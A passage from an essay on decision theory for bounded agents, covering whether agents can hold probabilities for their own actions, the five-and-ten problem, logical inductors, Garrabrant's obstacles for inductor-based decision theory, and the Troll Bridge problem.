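The most common reply is that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities. Rabinowicz argues that if offering a bet can change the probability of an event, betting rates no longer measure that probability. This doesn't show that there is no probability. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek gives the example of being highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a million-dollar bet on it, he would still be awake at 5 a.m. The bet would be a poor measure of his original confidence, which was justified before anyone offered the bet. James Joyce's *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting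 One's Own Actions* (2002) replies to Levi along similar lines, arguing that his case relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

Hájek also argues directly for action probabilities. While we deliberate, we are uncertain about what we will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Someone choosing between jobs at two universities may become more likely to accept one of them when the dean raises the salary by $10,000, even though they are still deciding. Everyone agrees that the person can have a probability for each option before and after deliberating, so the strong thesis implies that these probabilities vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. The gaps would also spread to other beliefs. If you are deciding whether to go on holiday to Iraq, and you believe that your wife will be worried if and only if you go, then the strong thesis implies that you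 can't have a probability for her being worried.

Of Hájek's arguments, his reply to Levi is the most relevant to bounded agents. Levi assumes that a rational agent is certain it will choose rationally, and infers that the agent is certain it won't choose a worse option. Hájek rejects the inference because working out which option is rational can take time, and meanwhile the agent may be certain that it will choose the best option without knowing which one that is. If an ideal agent sees the answer immediately, it never deliberates, and the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation. This reply restates premise 1, and I think it is a good one.

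It is less help in the five-and-ten problem, where working out which option is rational takes no time at all. There, Hájek has to rely on his other objection, that rational agents shouldn't be certain that they will choose rationally. The amount of doubt matters. Suppose an agent is certain that it takes the larger sum, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the $5 bill is a misprint that a collector would buy for $20. Given this rule, the agent takes the $5 only if it is a misprint. So

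E[U | 5] = 20 and E[U | 10] = 10,

and an agent that follows EDT takes the $5, which is almost certainly worth $5. (This is the informal argument from the wiki, "if I take the $5, it must be worth more", with numbers added.) By taking it, the agent also breaks the rule that it was certain of.

Now let the agent think that it breaks the rule with probability f, whether or not the bill is a misprint. Then

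E[U | 5] = (20 × 0.001 × (1 − f) + 5 × 0.999 × f) / (0.001 × (1 − f) + 0.999 × f).

With f at 1%, this comes to about $6.35, so the agent takes the $10. The estimate drops below $10 once f is above about 0.2%, or one choice in 500. Some self-doubt therefore protects the agent here, but how much it needs depends on the details of the problem. Reliable agents are more at risk than unreliable ones, because a long record of always taking the larger sum is good evidence that f is small.

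Joyce defends action probabilities on a condition that this agent violates. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote him as saying that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always fallacious. Joyce thinks we can allow action probabilities without permitting this reasoning, as long as an action's probability plays no part in calculating any action's expected utility. This is easy to arrange in causal decision theory, which Joyce defends. In EDT, the action probabilities don't always cancel. In the misprint example, the estimate for the $5 falls from $20 to $6.35 as the agent becomes more likely to take it.

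Joyce also explains where action probabilities come from. On his account, an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling, so it doesn't need to base them on prior evidence about what it tends to do. As an option looks better, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on that option, and when it is certain, it has decided. Hájek describes a similar model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which an agent repeatedly raises the probabilities of options that look better than its current mixture, until the probability of one option is virtually 1. These models support premise 2 early in deliberation. But the probabilities of the other options shrink as the agent approaches a decision, so a final check just before acting would use conditional expectations with very small denominators.

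### Is the dispute about words?

Liu and Price think much of the disagreement over Levi's claim is terminological. They list Arif Ahmed, Joyce and Rabinowicz among the philosophers who think the claim is false or the case for it is weak. If we follow the philosopher Frank Ramsey and define a probability by the gambles a person would choose, then a person has no probability for a choice they are currently making, because a gamble on that choice is just an extra reward for making it. But it is trivial to build a model that does have such probabilities. Liu and Price imagine an agent whose phone has Siri forecast what he will do from his "likes", restaurant bookings and purchases. If we count Siri's forecasts as the agent's own, then he has action probabilities while he deliberates.

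*Heart of DARCness* (2019) describes two machines that choose at random. Partial Dice Head tosses an internal coin and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its processor and tosses that, and it can't estimate anything until the processor lands. Whether a machine can forecast its own action while choosing therefore depends on its design. This makes premise 2 hard to defend as a general truth about agents, and also hard to refute in general.

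Liu and Price think there is something right in Levi's claim. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you consider whether it is raining instead of examining your beliefs. Similarly, if the owner of a bed and breakfast asks whether you will have toast today, you consider whether to have toast. If she then asks whether you expect to order toast today, she seems to be repeating the question. You could answer by looking at your past breakfasts, as Siri would, but then you would be studying yourself instead of making up your mind. The point concerns people who take responsibility for their choices, and Liu and Price accept that Levi's claim is false on other uses of the word "agent".

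This distinction also explains why being predictable doesn't stop an agent from choosing. Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that people who use decision theory in AI assume an agent's actions are predictable from its architecture and inputs. He suggests that an agent can perform an act, in the sense that matters for decision theory, if different beliefs or desires would have led it to a decision that brings the act about. An agent that is certain to take the $10 can still take the $5 in this sense, because it would have taken the $5 if it had wanted less money.

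### Conditional expectations without action probabilities

If Levi and Spohn are right that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own actions, the reply has a bigger problem than 0/0. The formula for E[U | a] divides by P(a), so it fails for every option, including the one the agent is about to choose. Levi accepts this consequence and says that his thesis is incompatible with Jeffrey's version of EDT.

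Levi still thinks that agents can compare their options by conditional probabilities. The theories compatible with his argument use the probabilities of consequences given each option, but not probabilities of the options themselves, and they recommend the same actions as Jeffrey's formula. Rabinowicz similarly suggests that an agent's probabilities can have gaps, as long as there is some way to fill them that makes the conditional probabilities equal the usual ratios. Hájek, who disagrees with Levi on most other points, also prefers to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio.

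Gaps in an agent's probabilities for its own actions are hard to maintain if the agent knows a lot about itself. Rabinowicz shows that conditional probabilities in both directions between an action and another event can determine the action's probability. Suppose a sealed note contains a forecast of which bill the agent will take. The agent thinks the note is 90% likely to be right whichever bill it takes, and that it is 90% likely to take the forecast bill whichever one that is. Then its probability of taking the $10 must be exactly one half, even if it never tried to forecast its own choice.

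Treating conditional probability as basic would also help agents that are certain of their choice. Someone with no chance of choosing torture could still have an expectation of what torture would be like, which explains Pruss's case more naturally than an appeal to seizures. An agent certain to take the $10 could likewise hold that E[U | 5] = 5. So the reply could drop premise 2 and still have defined conditional expectations.

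But the laws of probability then no longer determine those expectations. Rabinowicz notes that if we allow conditional probabilities on events of probability zero, we should require them to match the ratio only where the condition has positive probability. This places no constraint on E[U | 10] for an agent that is certain it will take the $5, so the agent can set it to 0 and take the $5, like the agent with q = 0 earlier. To rule out that value, we would have to say what makes an estimate of an untaken action correct, which is what a theory of logical counterfactuals is supposed to do.

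## What does a logical inductor come to believe about its own actions?

An agent with a log of its past behaviour, a trusted witness or a rule about itself can be certain of its choice without simulating its own program. An agent that starts with none of these might still become certain by watching what it does. Whether it would depends on how a bounded reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it hasn't had time to check, which standard probability theory doesn't cover. The best-developed account comes from MIRI. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines the logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises those probabilities day by day. Some of these sentences are about what particular programs will output, so an agent that uses an inductor can get probabilities for its own program's output.

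### A market in logical sentences

A logical inductor's probabilities are prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the market price is Pₙ(φ), between 0 and 1, and anybody can buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 90 cents means a probability of 90%.

A separate program, the deductive process, slowly releases theorems. In the standard example, on day n it releases every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. If a program halts and outputs 10, the sentence "this program outputs 10" will eventually appear, because a complete record of the program's run is a proof, though this may take a very long time.

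Traders are programs that bet against the market. Each day, a trader issues buy and sell orders based on the prices so far. It must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, so n² steps would be fine but 2ⁿ would not. Its orders must also change continuously as prices change. For example, it can't buy one share at every price below 50 cents and sell one share at every price from 50 cents up, because its order would jump at 50.

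Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process releases the sentence, the trader's possible losses grow by 50 cents a day. After that, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its possible losses are bounded.

A trader can also do this with sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5, and its shares are worth at least $10 whichever sentence is true. To count gains like this, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every world that fits the theorems released so far, where a world assigns true or false to every sentence. A trader exploits the market if these valuations,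 taken over all days and all such worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

A logical inductor is any market that no efficient trader exploits. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner about logic should have, most of them taken from earlier writers. The team designed inductors to have only two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and the other ten follow from those.

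"Logical Induction" shows that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm merges a growing collection of traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. These gains add up to at most $1 over all days, so the large trader can't exploit the market, and neither can any of the traders inside it.

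### Predicting an action without computing it

The most important result for self-prediction is called provability induction. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems, and suppose a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the sentences are all refutable, the limit is 0 instead of 1. The sentences have to be quick to write down, but the proof of φₙ can be so long that the deductive process won't reach it until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the next ones before he could check them.

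Consider an agent that is offered the $5 and the $10 every day, consults the market's prices before choosing, and always takes the $10. Running the agent to find its choice on day n requires reproducing the market's prices up to day n. Suppose this takes the deductive process until day 2ⁿ. The inductor then can't work out the agent's choice in time, because the agent chooses only after seeing the inductor's prices. This is premise 1 of the bounded-reasoner reply.

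But the sentence "on day n the agent takes the $10" is easy to write down, and it is a theorem for every n, because a record of the agent's run would prove it. By provability induction, the price of this sentence tends to $1, and the price of "on day n the agent takes the $5" tends to $0.

If the price did not tend to $1, a trader could exploit the market. Suppose the price fell to 90 cents or below on infinitely many days. The trader buys a share on the first such day, waits for the deductive process to confirm what the agent did, and collects $1, gaining at least 10 cents. It then does the same at the next low price. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so it never has more than $1 at risk, and its gains have no limit. The same argument works for any other threshold below $1.

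This trader needs two adjustments to be legitimate. To make its orders continuous, it buys a whole share at 90 cents or below, nothing at 95 cents or above, and a fraction that shrinks linearly as the price rises in between. To stay efficient, it uses only a limited number of steps each day to check whether its last share has paid out. It may find out late, but this only delays its next purchase.

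The inductor can also become confident well before the day of the choice. The sentence "On day n² the agent takes the $10" is just as easy to write down, so its price on day n also tends to $1. An inductor that had learned this pattern by day 1,000 would be nearly certain of what the agent will do on day 1,000,000. In Joyce's and Skyrms's models of deliberation, an agent's probability for an option approaches 1 as it finishes deliberating, whereas here the probability approaches 1 before the agent starts deliberating.

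The inductor would also learn any pattern in the agent's choices that an efficient program can compute, such as taking the $10 on even days and the $5 on odd days. Uncertainty remains when the choices look random to every efficient trader. Suppose that each day the agent takes the $10 unless a certain digit of pi is a 7, and that the digit's position grows so fast from day to day that no efficient method can predict the digit. By another of the paper's theorems, the price of "on day n the agent takes the $10" then tends to 0.9.

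The bounded-reasoner reply needs this type of uncertainty because it comes from limited compute and doesn't fade with experience. But it arises only when the decision is hard to predict. The choice between $5 and $10 is easy, and when an agent reliably chooses well in an easy problem, its choices are very easy to learn to predict.

### Predicting an action that depends on a price

Now suppose the agent takes the $10 whenever the price of some sentence φₙ is above 0.7. Predicting the agent means predicting the market's own price, on the same day that the market sets it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that inductors learn to do this. Take any bounds aₙ and bₙ, and any efficiently computable sequence of positive margins δₙ that shrinks to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that

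- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

If the price of φₙ stays around 0.75, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the price is above 0.7. Inductors also learn that provably equivalent sentences should have the same price, so it becomes nearly certain that the agent takes the $10. The bounds can depend on the day's prices, so the result also covers an agent that compares two prices and picks the option with the higher one. The inductor stays uncertain only while the two prices are within the margin δₙ of each other.

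A related theorem concerns later beliefs. For a later day f(n),

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] → 0,

where Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n. If the inductor expects to be 99% sure tomorrow that the agent will take the $10, then, once it has learned how its expectations work, it is already about 99% sure today. So an agent of this type can be unsure because it hasn't finished thinking, but only if it doesn't know where its thinking will lead.

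### A sentence that is true if its price is low

The contrarian agent, which does the opposite of any forecast it hears, seems to make accurate self-prediction impossible. For a logical inductor the corresponding problem is a sentence about its own price. Let p be a rational number between 0 and 1, and let χₙ be a sentence that provably satisfies

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < p.

Gödel's diagonal lemma, the usual method for constructing self-referential sentences in logic, gives such a sentence for every n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p as n grows.

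Suppose p = 0.8. If the price is clearly below 80 cents, χₙ is true, so its share will pay $1 and traders buy. If the price is clearly above 80 cents, χₙ is false and traders sell. If a trader could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every other price, there would be no price at which trading stops. So each trader's order must vary continuously with the price, which means that a trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must do neither at some price in between. The market price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. To such a trader, the price seems 80% likely to be slightly below 80 cents and 20% likely to be slightly above, so the share seems 80% likely to pay $1 and 80 cents is a fair price for it.

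The paper gives a human version of this. A friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Being confident at that time that the claim is true would put your probability above 80% and make the claim false, while being confident that it is false would make it true. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability is pushed so close to 80% that you don't know what the scanner will report.

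### Five simple agents

These results determine what an inductor expects of several simple agents that consult it about themselves. Let xₙ be the price of "on day n the agent takes the $10", and let ε be a small probability, such as 0.01. For the last three agents, a ticket replaces the $5 bill. The ticket wins $10 half the time, unpredictably, so it is worth $5 on average. Each round then ends in a $10 win or nothing, and taking the $10 bill always counts as a win.

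| Agent | Rule on day n | Where xₙ settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrarian | Take the $10 if xₙ < 1/2, otherwise the $5 | 1/2 |
| Biased contrarian | Take the $10 if xₙ < p, otherwise the $5 | p |
| Maximizer | Take the option with the higher conditional probability of winning | 1 if the agent settles on the $10, 0 if it settles on the ticket |
| Maximizer with forced tries | Take any option whose price is below ε, otherwise act as the maximizer | 1 − ε |
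| Copier with forced tries | Take any option whose price is below ε, otherwise take the $10 as often as the agent expects to have taken it, given that it won | 1 − ε |

The first two agents turn "the agent takes the $10" into the paradoxical sentence χₙ, so the price goes to 1/2 or p. Both programs are deterministic, but to any efficient observer they look like coin tosses. The resemblance is imperfect, because the contrarian might take the same bill for a long run of days, as long as no efficient trader could have predicted the run. The fraction of days on which it takes the $10 need not converge to 1/2, but it comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 infinitely often.

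The maximizer follows EDT, with winning as its utility. The theorems don't determine which option it settles on, because that depends on whether its conditional probabilities are right. But the inductor comes to expect whichever option the maximizer settles on, so an agent could predict its own action almost perfectly while being wrong about what the other action would lead to.

With forced tries, this agent gets enough feedback about both options to learn that the $10 is better. From then on it takes the ticket only when the ticket's price is below ε, that is, when xₙ is above about 1 − ε. So "the agent takes the $10" is again a paradoxical sentence, with p = 1 − ε. The inductor's confidence in that sentence can't stay above 1 − ε for long, because the agent would then take the ticket. Premise 2 easily holds for this agent, but it holds because of a line in the agent's program, so a faster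 computer would make no difference.

The copier asks what it probably did, given that it won, and then acts with those probabilities. (It can do this without a source of randomness, by using the biased contrarian's trick and taking the $10 whenever xₙ is below the target.) If its probability of taking the $10 is x, and its estimates are accurate, the target is

x / (x + (1 − x)/2) = 2x / (1 + x).

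The target is about 0.67 for x = 0.5 and about 0.95 for x = 0.9. It is higher than x for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent takes the $10 on every day when it isn't forced to try the ticket, rather than becoming gradually more likely to take it, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 4/5 to 8/9. An inductor that quoted an intermediate price would lose money to traders who bet on this pattern, so the price settles at 1 − ε, as it does for the maximizer with forced tries.

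### No rate, and possibly a zero

All of these results hold in the limit. Provability induction guarantees that, for any tolerance, the price eventually stays within that tolerance of $1, but it puts no bound on when. The delay could be very long. Suppose the trader in the proof buys its first share on day 10 and the share pays out on day 1,024. If it buys its second share on day 1,025, that share pays out on day 2¹⁰²⁵, a 309-digit number. The market could misprice the agent's action on every day in between without losing anything more to this trader. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to keep the proofs simple and that cleverer traders would profit sooner.

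They also prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and every tolerance, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that tolerance of $1. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, by searching for a proof while also watching for a price lower than the program allows. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than $1. But no program can decide this for every sentence. It might still be possible to calculate a convergence rate for a particular inductor and agent.

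The criterion also places no constraint on any single day. Changing the prices on finitely many days makes only a bounded difference to what a trader gains, so one could set the prices for the first million days to anything and still have a logical inductor. These theorems therefore don't undermine premise 2 for an agent facing a choice for the first time. They apply to agents that make the same kind of choice many times, and even there they concern an algorithm that its designers call impractical.

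The defender can also point out that a price can tend to 0 without ever reaching it. If the price of "the agent takes the $5" is 1/n on day n, then premise 2 is true every day and E[U | 5] is always defined. But the theorem equally allows a price of exactly 0, and the inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does assign such prices. On any given day, it gives nonzero prices only to the finitely many sentences that its current traders might trade.

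Another property of inductors, which the paper calls non-dogmatism, doesn't rule this out. Under non-dogmatism, the price of a sentence doesn't tend to 0 unless the axioms refute it. This resembles premise 2, but it doesn't cover the actions an agent doesn't take. The agent's program halts, so the axioms settle what it does on each day. If it takes the $10 on day 7, they refute "on day 7 the agent takes the $5", and the price of that sentence must go to 0 as the days pass.

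So when the inductor estimates what taking the $5 would bring, it may have to condition on a sentence whose price is tiny or zero. Garrabrant and colleagues list the question of what would follow from something false among their open problems. An inductor has to allow that a false sentence might be true until the deductive process rules it out, which gives some reason to expect sensible conditional probabilities up to that point. But Garrabrant and colleagues have no proof that the probabilities are sensible.

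## If every action keeps some probability, are the conditional expectations right?

An inductor that has learned an agent's habits assigns a probability near zero to the action the agent avoids. If that probability never reaches exactly zero, E[U | a] exists for both bills every day. But premise 4 requires these expectations to be good enough to choose by, and a small positive probability does little to ensure that.

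### What the small probability consists of

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.002 to taking the $10. It could end up with that bill in two ways. With probability 0.0015 it malfunctions, takes the $10 and then loses it. With probability 0.0005 it chooses the $10 in the ordinary way and keeps it. So

E[U | 10] = (0.0015 × 0 + 0.0005 × 10) / 0.002 = 2.5,

and the agent takes the $5.

Every number here could be correct. Out of a million such agents, about 2,000 would take the $10, and they would end up with $2.50 on average because 1,500 of them are broken. Someone who saw one of these agents take the $10, and knew nothing else about it, should expect it to end up with $2.50. But an agent that is working properly isn't a random member of that group, and it would get $10 if it took the $10.

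In Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example, damage accounts for the whole probability of the better action. Here it accounts for three quarters, which is enough to cause the same mistake. Demski and Garrabrant use a version in which you almost always take the left path and would go right only if damaged. They write, "If this reasoning in itself is why you always go left, you've gone wrong." An agent might have a good reason to go left, such as a cliff on the right. The mistake is to avoid the right-hand path because going right would be a sign of damage, when it is a sign of damage only because the agent avoids it.

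The five-and-ten numbers contain the same circle. Let m be the probability that the agent takes the $10 through a malfunction and c the probability that it takes the $10 by ordinary choice. Then

E[U | 10] = 10c / (m + c),

which is above $5 exactly when c is greater than m. The hardware determines m, but c is the agent's forecast of the choice it is about to make using this estimate. With m at 0.0015, an agent that starts with c at 0.5 values the $10 at $9.97, takes it, and is right to expect that it will do so again. An agent that starts with c at 0.0005 takes the $5, becomes surer that it takes the $5, and lowers c further.

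Taylor argues that any positive probability of taking the $10 gets an EDT agent out of its loop of taking the $5. This holds if the agent could only take the $10 by ordinary choice. If it could also take the $10 through a malfunction, the loop is stable until c exceeds m. Better hardware makes the loop easier to escape by lowering m, but better self-prediction makes it harder, because an agent that sees itself take the $5 every day will keep lowering c while the rate of cosmic rays stays the same.

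An agent could try to avoid the problem by also conditioning on not malfunctioning. In this example, E[U | 10 and no malfunction] is $10. The agent would need to recognise every kind of malfunction that could make it take the $10. It would also need c to stay above zero, because if it were certain that it takes the $5 whenever it isn't malfunctioning, the expectation would again be 0/0. Even then, it would be dividing by 0.0005 instead of 0.002, and estimates become more fragile as the divisor shrinks.

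### Errors that grow as the probability shrinks

The formula for the conditional expectation can be written as

E[U | 10] = J / P(10),

where J, the joint term, is the sum of u · P(U = u and the agent takes the $10). If the $10 bill really brings $10, J should be ten times P(10). Suppose the agent's figure for J is 0.01 too low.

| P(10) | Correct J | Agent's J | Agent's E[U \| 10] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
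| 0.5 | 5.00 | 4.99 | $9.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | $9.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | $9.00 |
| 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | $5.00 |

J is too low by 0.01 if the agent underestimates the probability that it takes the $10 and gets $10 for it by only one in a thousand. This error lowers the conditional expectation for taking the $10 by two cents when the agent is evenly split, but by $5 when the probability of taking the $10 is 0.002. In the second case the agent is indifferent between the bills, and with a slightly larger error it would prefer the $5.

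To choose correctly, the agent needs J to within 5 × P(10), so each time the action probability falls by a factor of ten, the agent needs ten times the precision. A bounded reasoner's probabilities are approximations, and nothing guarantees that they improve fastest where the agent needs them most. Suppose that on day n an agent gives probability 1/n to taking the $10 and probability 1/n² to taking the $10 and getting $10 for it. If the agent in fact takes the $5 every day, neither event happens, and both probabilities correctly converge to zero. But their ratio is 1/n, so the agent values the $10 bill at 10/n dollars, which is one cent on day 1,000.

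If J is instead 0.01 too high at an action probability of 0.002, the agent values the $10 bill at $15, takes it, and learns what it is worth. If J is too low, the agent leaves the bill and doesn't learn its value. Experience therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates.

### A trader whose bets never come due

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) argues that a logical inductor can make lasting mistakes of this kind, even though traders make money by correcting bad prices. On day n, the paper's agent gets E[U | 5] and E[U | 10] from the inductor. It takes the $5 if E[U | 5] is higher and the $10 otherwise. The agent's utility is a tenth of the bill's value, so 0.5 or 1. Garrabrant claims that with at least one logical inductor, this agent eventually takes the $5 every day, which would rule out a general proof that it eventually takes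 the $10 every day.

His construction follows the usual algorithm for building an inductor, except that one trader starts with most of the wealth. This trader spends its money on conditional contracts that keep E[U | 5] near 0.5 and E[U | 10] near 0. A conditional contract is a bet that the parties cancel if the condition turns out false, and a trader can assemble one from ordinary shares. Suppose the share "the agent takes the $10" costs 4 cents, and the share "the agent takes the $10 and gets utility 1" costs 2 cents. The market is then giving the $10 a 50% chance of paying off, given that the agent takes it. A trader who wants to push this figure down sells 100 of the 2-cent shares and buys 50 of the 4-cent shares, at a net cost of zero. The result depends on what the agent does:

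- If the agent takes the $5, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader has neither gained nor lost.
- If the agent takes the $10 and gets utility 1, the trader owes $100, collects $50 and is down $50.
- If the agent takes the $10 and doesn't get utility 1, the trader collects $50 and owes nothing.

The wealthy trader's bets about the $10 are false, and it would lose heavily if the agent ever took that bill. But its bets are the reason that the agent takes the $5. Its contracts on the $10 are therefore void every day, its contracts on the $5 are accurate, and it has the same wealth the next morning to do it all again. A smaller trader that knows the $10 is worth 1 can take the other side, but its contracts are void too, so it never earns enough to move the price. (The construction assumes that the deductive process settles each day's action and payoff before the next day. If it is slower,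 the wealthy trader can use a sparser sequence of days.)

This is compatible with everything Garrabrant and colleagues proved about self-prediction. The price of "the agent takes the $10" still goes to zero, but no trader can profit from a false conditional price, because the agent never takes the $10.

Garrabrant claims that such an inductor exists, which doesn't imply that every inductor leads the agent to take the $5. If most of the wealth had started with a trader that bets truthfully on both bills, the agent would take the $10, and that trader's contracts would pay as expected. So the definition of a logical inductor is too weak to guarantee the right choice, and a defender of premise 4 can't rely on it. But we can't estimate from the construction how often an unrigged inductor would go wrong.

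The commenter William_S asked whether the wealthy trader was representative of the underlying difficulty. Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, answered that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so people use something like worst-case analysis, with an adversarial trader. He thought it reasonable to expect the problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question.

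William_S also proposed a repair in which the designer, before each decision, could bring in traders rich enough to keep the probability of every action above some small ε, without requiring the agent to take every action that often. This is very close to the bounded-reasoner reply, since the agent stays uncertain of its choice but never has to do anything it thinks is worse. Eisenstat didn't see how it would work, because the problematic trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10, not if the market merely gives that action some probability.

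### Proven facts and the order of proofs

Eisenstat also pointed out that Garrabrant's example has an easy fix. If the inductor's probabilities obey the rules of propositional logic, and it gives probability 1 to anything already proved, the agent gets this problem right. The sentence "if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1" follows directly from the definition of the utility. Since that sentence has probability 1, the probability that the agent takes the $10 and gets anything else is exactly 0. So if the agent gives any positive probability to taking the $10, E[U | 10] is 1.

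An ordinary inductor only brings the price of that sentence close to 1. If the price is 0.999, a probability of 0.001 is left for "the agent takes the $10 and doesn't get utility 1". This is harmless if P(10) is 0.5. But if P(10) is also 0.001, that remaining probability covers every case in which the agent takes the $10, and the conditional expectation could be 0.

The fix works because the agent can prove what each bill is worth. Eisenstat said the example was only an illustration, and that the real motivation was decision problems where the agent lacks the compute to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. The bounded-reasoner reply is about these problems. Another commenter noted that agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that settles which programs halt, avoid the problem without any special rule. The commenter concluded that the trouble is "about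 the approximation, not the thing being approximated". If so, it is a problem for bounded agents in particular.

A forum post from February 2018, *passing troll bridge*, concludes that Garrabrant's argument for inductors settling on different bills is invalid as it stands. The standard algorithm limits each trader's bets according to how much the trader could lose. Once the deductive process has proved a sentence, buying shares in it can't lose money, so the limit disappears. If a proof appears that the $10 pays $10, a trader with hardly any money can buy enough shares in that sentence to overwhelm the wealthy trader, and the agent takes the $10. The post's author still strongly suspects that one could make any given inductor settle on either bill by choosing the order in which proofs appear. The post also describes a modified algorithm that caps the size of bets, which lets a rich trader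 enforce its preferred estimates. The result isn't technically a logical inductor, but the post claims that it keeps all the properties proved in the original paper.

Decision markets face the same obstacle. In these markets, forecasters predict what would happen under each option, and somebody uses the forecasts to pick one. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that only one decision gets made, so only one of the conditional forecasts can be checked. The usual payment schemes, which make honesty a forecaster's best policy in ordinary prediction markets, therefore no longer do so. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a market that always picks the top-rated option doesn't always reward truthful forecasts, whatever scoring rule it uses. The solution is to choose at random, giving every option a positive probability. Forecasters don't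 need to know these probabilities as long as they trust that none is zero. But the market must actually choose at random, so being unsure which option a predictable market will pick isn't enough.

### Troll Bridge

Garrabrant's wealthy trader can sustain a false estimate because the agent has no experience of the $10. In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent instead rejects an action because it has a proof that the action will go badly. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Eisenstat. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version without the troll, in which the agent gets 10 if it acts and Peano arithmetic is consistent, 0 if it acts and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and 5 if it doesn't act.

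In Demski's telling, an agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely brings 10, being blown up brings −10 and staying put brings 0. The agent uses conditional expectations, and its probabilities respect logic, so anything it can prove has probability 1 and anything it can refute has probability 0. It chooses as follows:

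```
if P(cross) = 0:      cross
if P(not cross) = 0:  don't cross
otherwise:            take the action with the higher E[U | a];
                      if they are equal, don't cross
```

The first two lines are a version of the chicken rule, which makes an agent do whatever it was certain it wouldn't do. The rule enforces premise 2 by ensuring that no action has probability zero, so the agent never has to calculate 0/0. The troll regards the first line as a dumb reason to cross, and blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of it.

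It seems the agent should cross, since the troll leaves it alone if it crosses because crossing has the higher expected utility. The difficulty is in what the agent can prove about the sentence Q, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose Q has a proof.
2. The agent's probabilities respect proofs, so Q has probability 1. Therefore E[U | cross] is −10, unless P(cross) is 0 and the expectation is undefined.
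3. Now suppose that the agent crosses. By its code, either P(cross) is 0 or crossing had a higher expected utility than staying.
4. Staying is worth 0 and crossing is worth −10, so crossing didn't have the higher expected utility. P(cross) must be 0.
5. So the agent crossed because of the chicken rule, the troll blew up the bridge, and the agent got −10.
6. Steps 3 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. That is Q. So if Q has a proof, Q is true, and the agent's logic can prove this from the code.
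7. By Löb's theorem, Q has a proof.

The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and stays where it is.

The chicken rule keeps P(cross) above zero, because the agent would cross if it were zero. The probability comes from the possibility that the agent's own logic is inconsistent. Given Q, the agent crosses only if its logic has refuted the statement that it crosses, and a consistent system wouldn't refute something that it could verify by running the agent's code. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't rule the possibility out. In the notation of the malfunction example, m is positive and c is exactly zero, so the agent judges crossing entirely by the cases in which its logic is inconsistent.

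The size of the risk doesn't affect the decision of the agent in Demski's post. If the agent weighed the risk and gave its logic a one-in-a-million chance of being inconsistent, it would value crossing at about 9.99998. But it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it would stay even if an explosion reduced its payoff by only 0.000001.

Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that example, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion and crossing to smoking.

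### Is the agent making a mistake?

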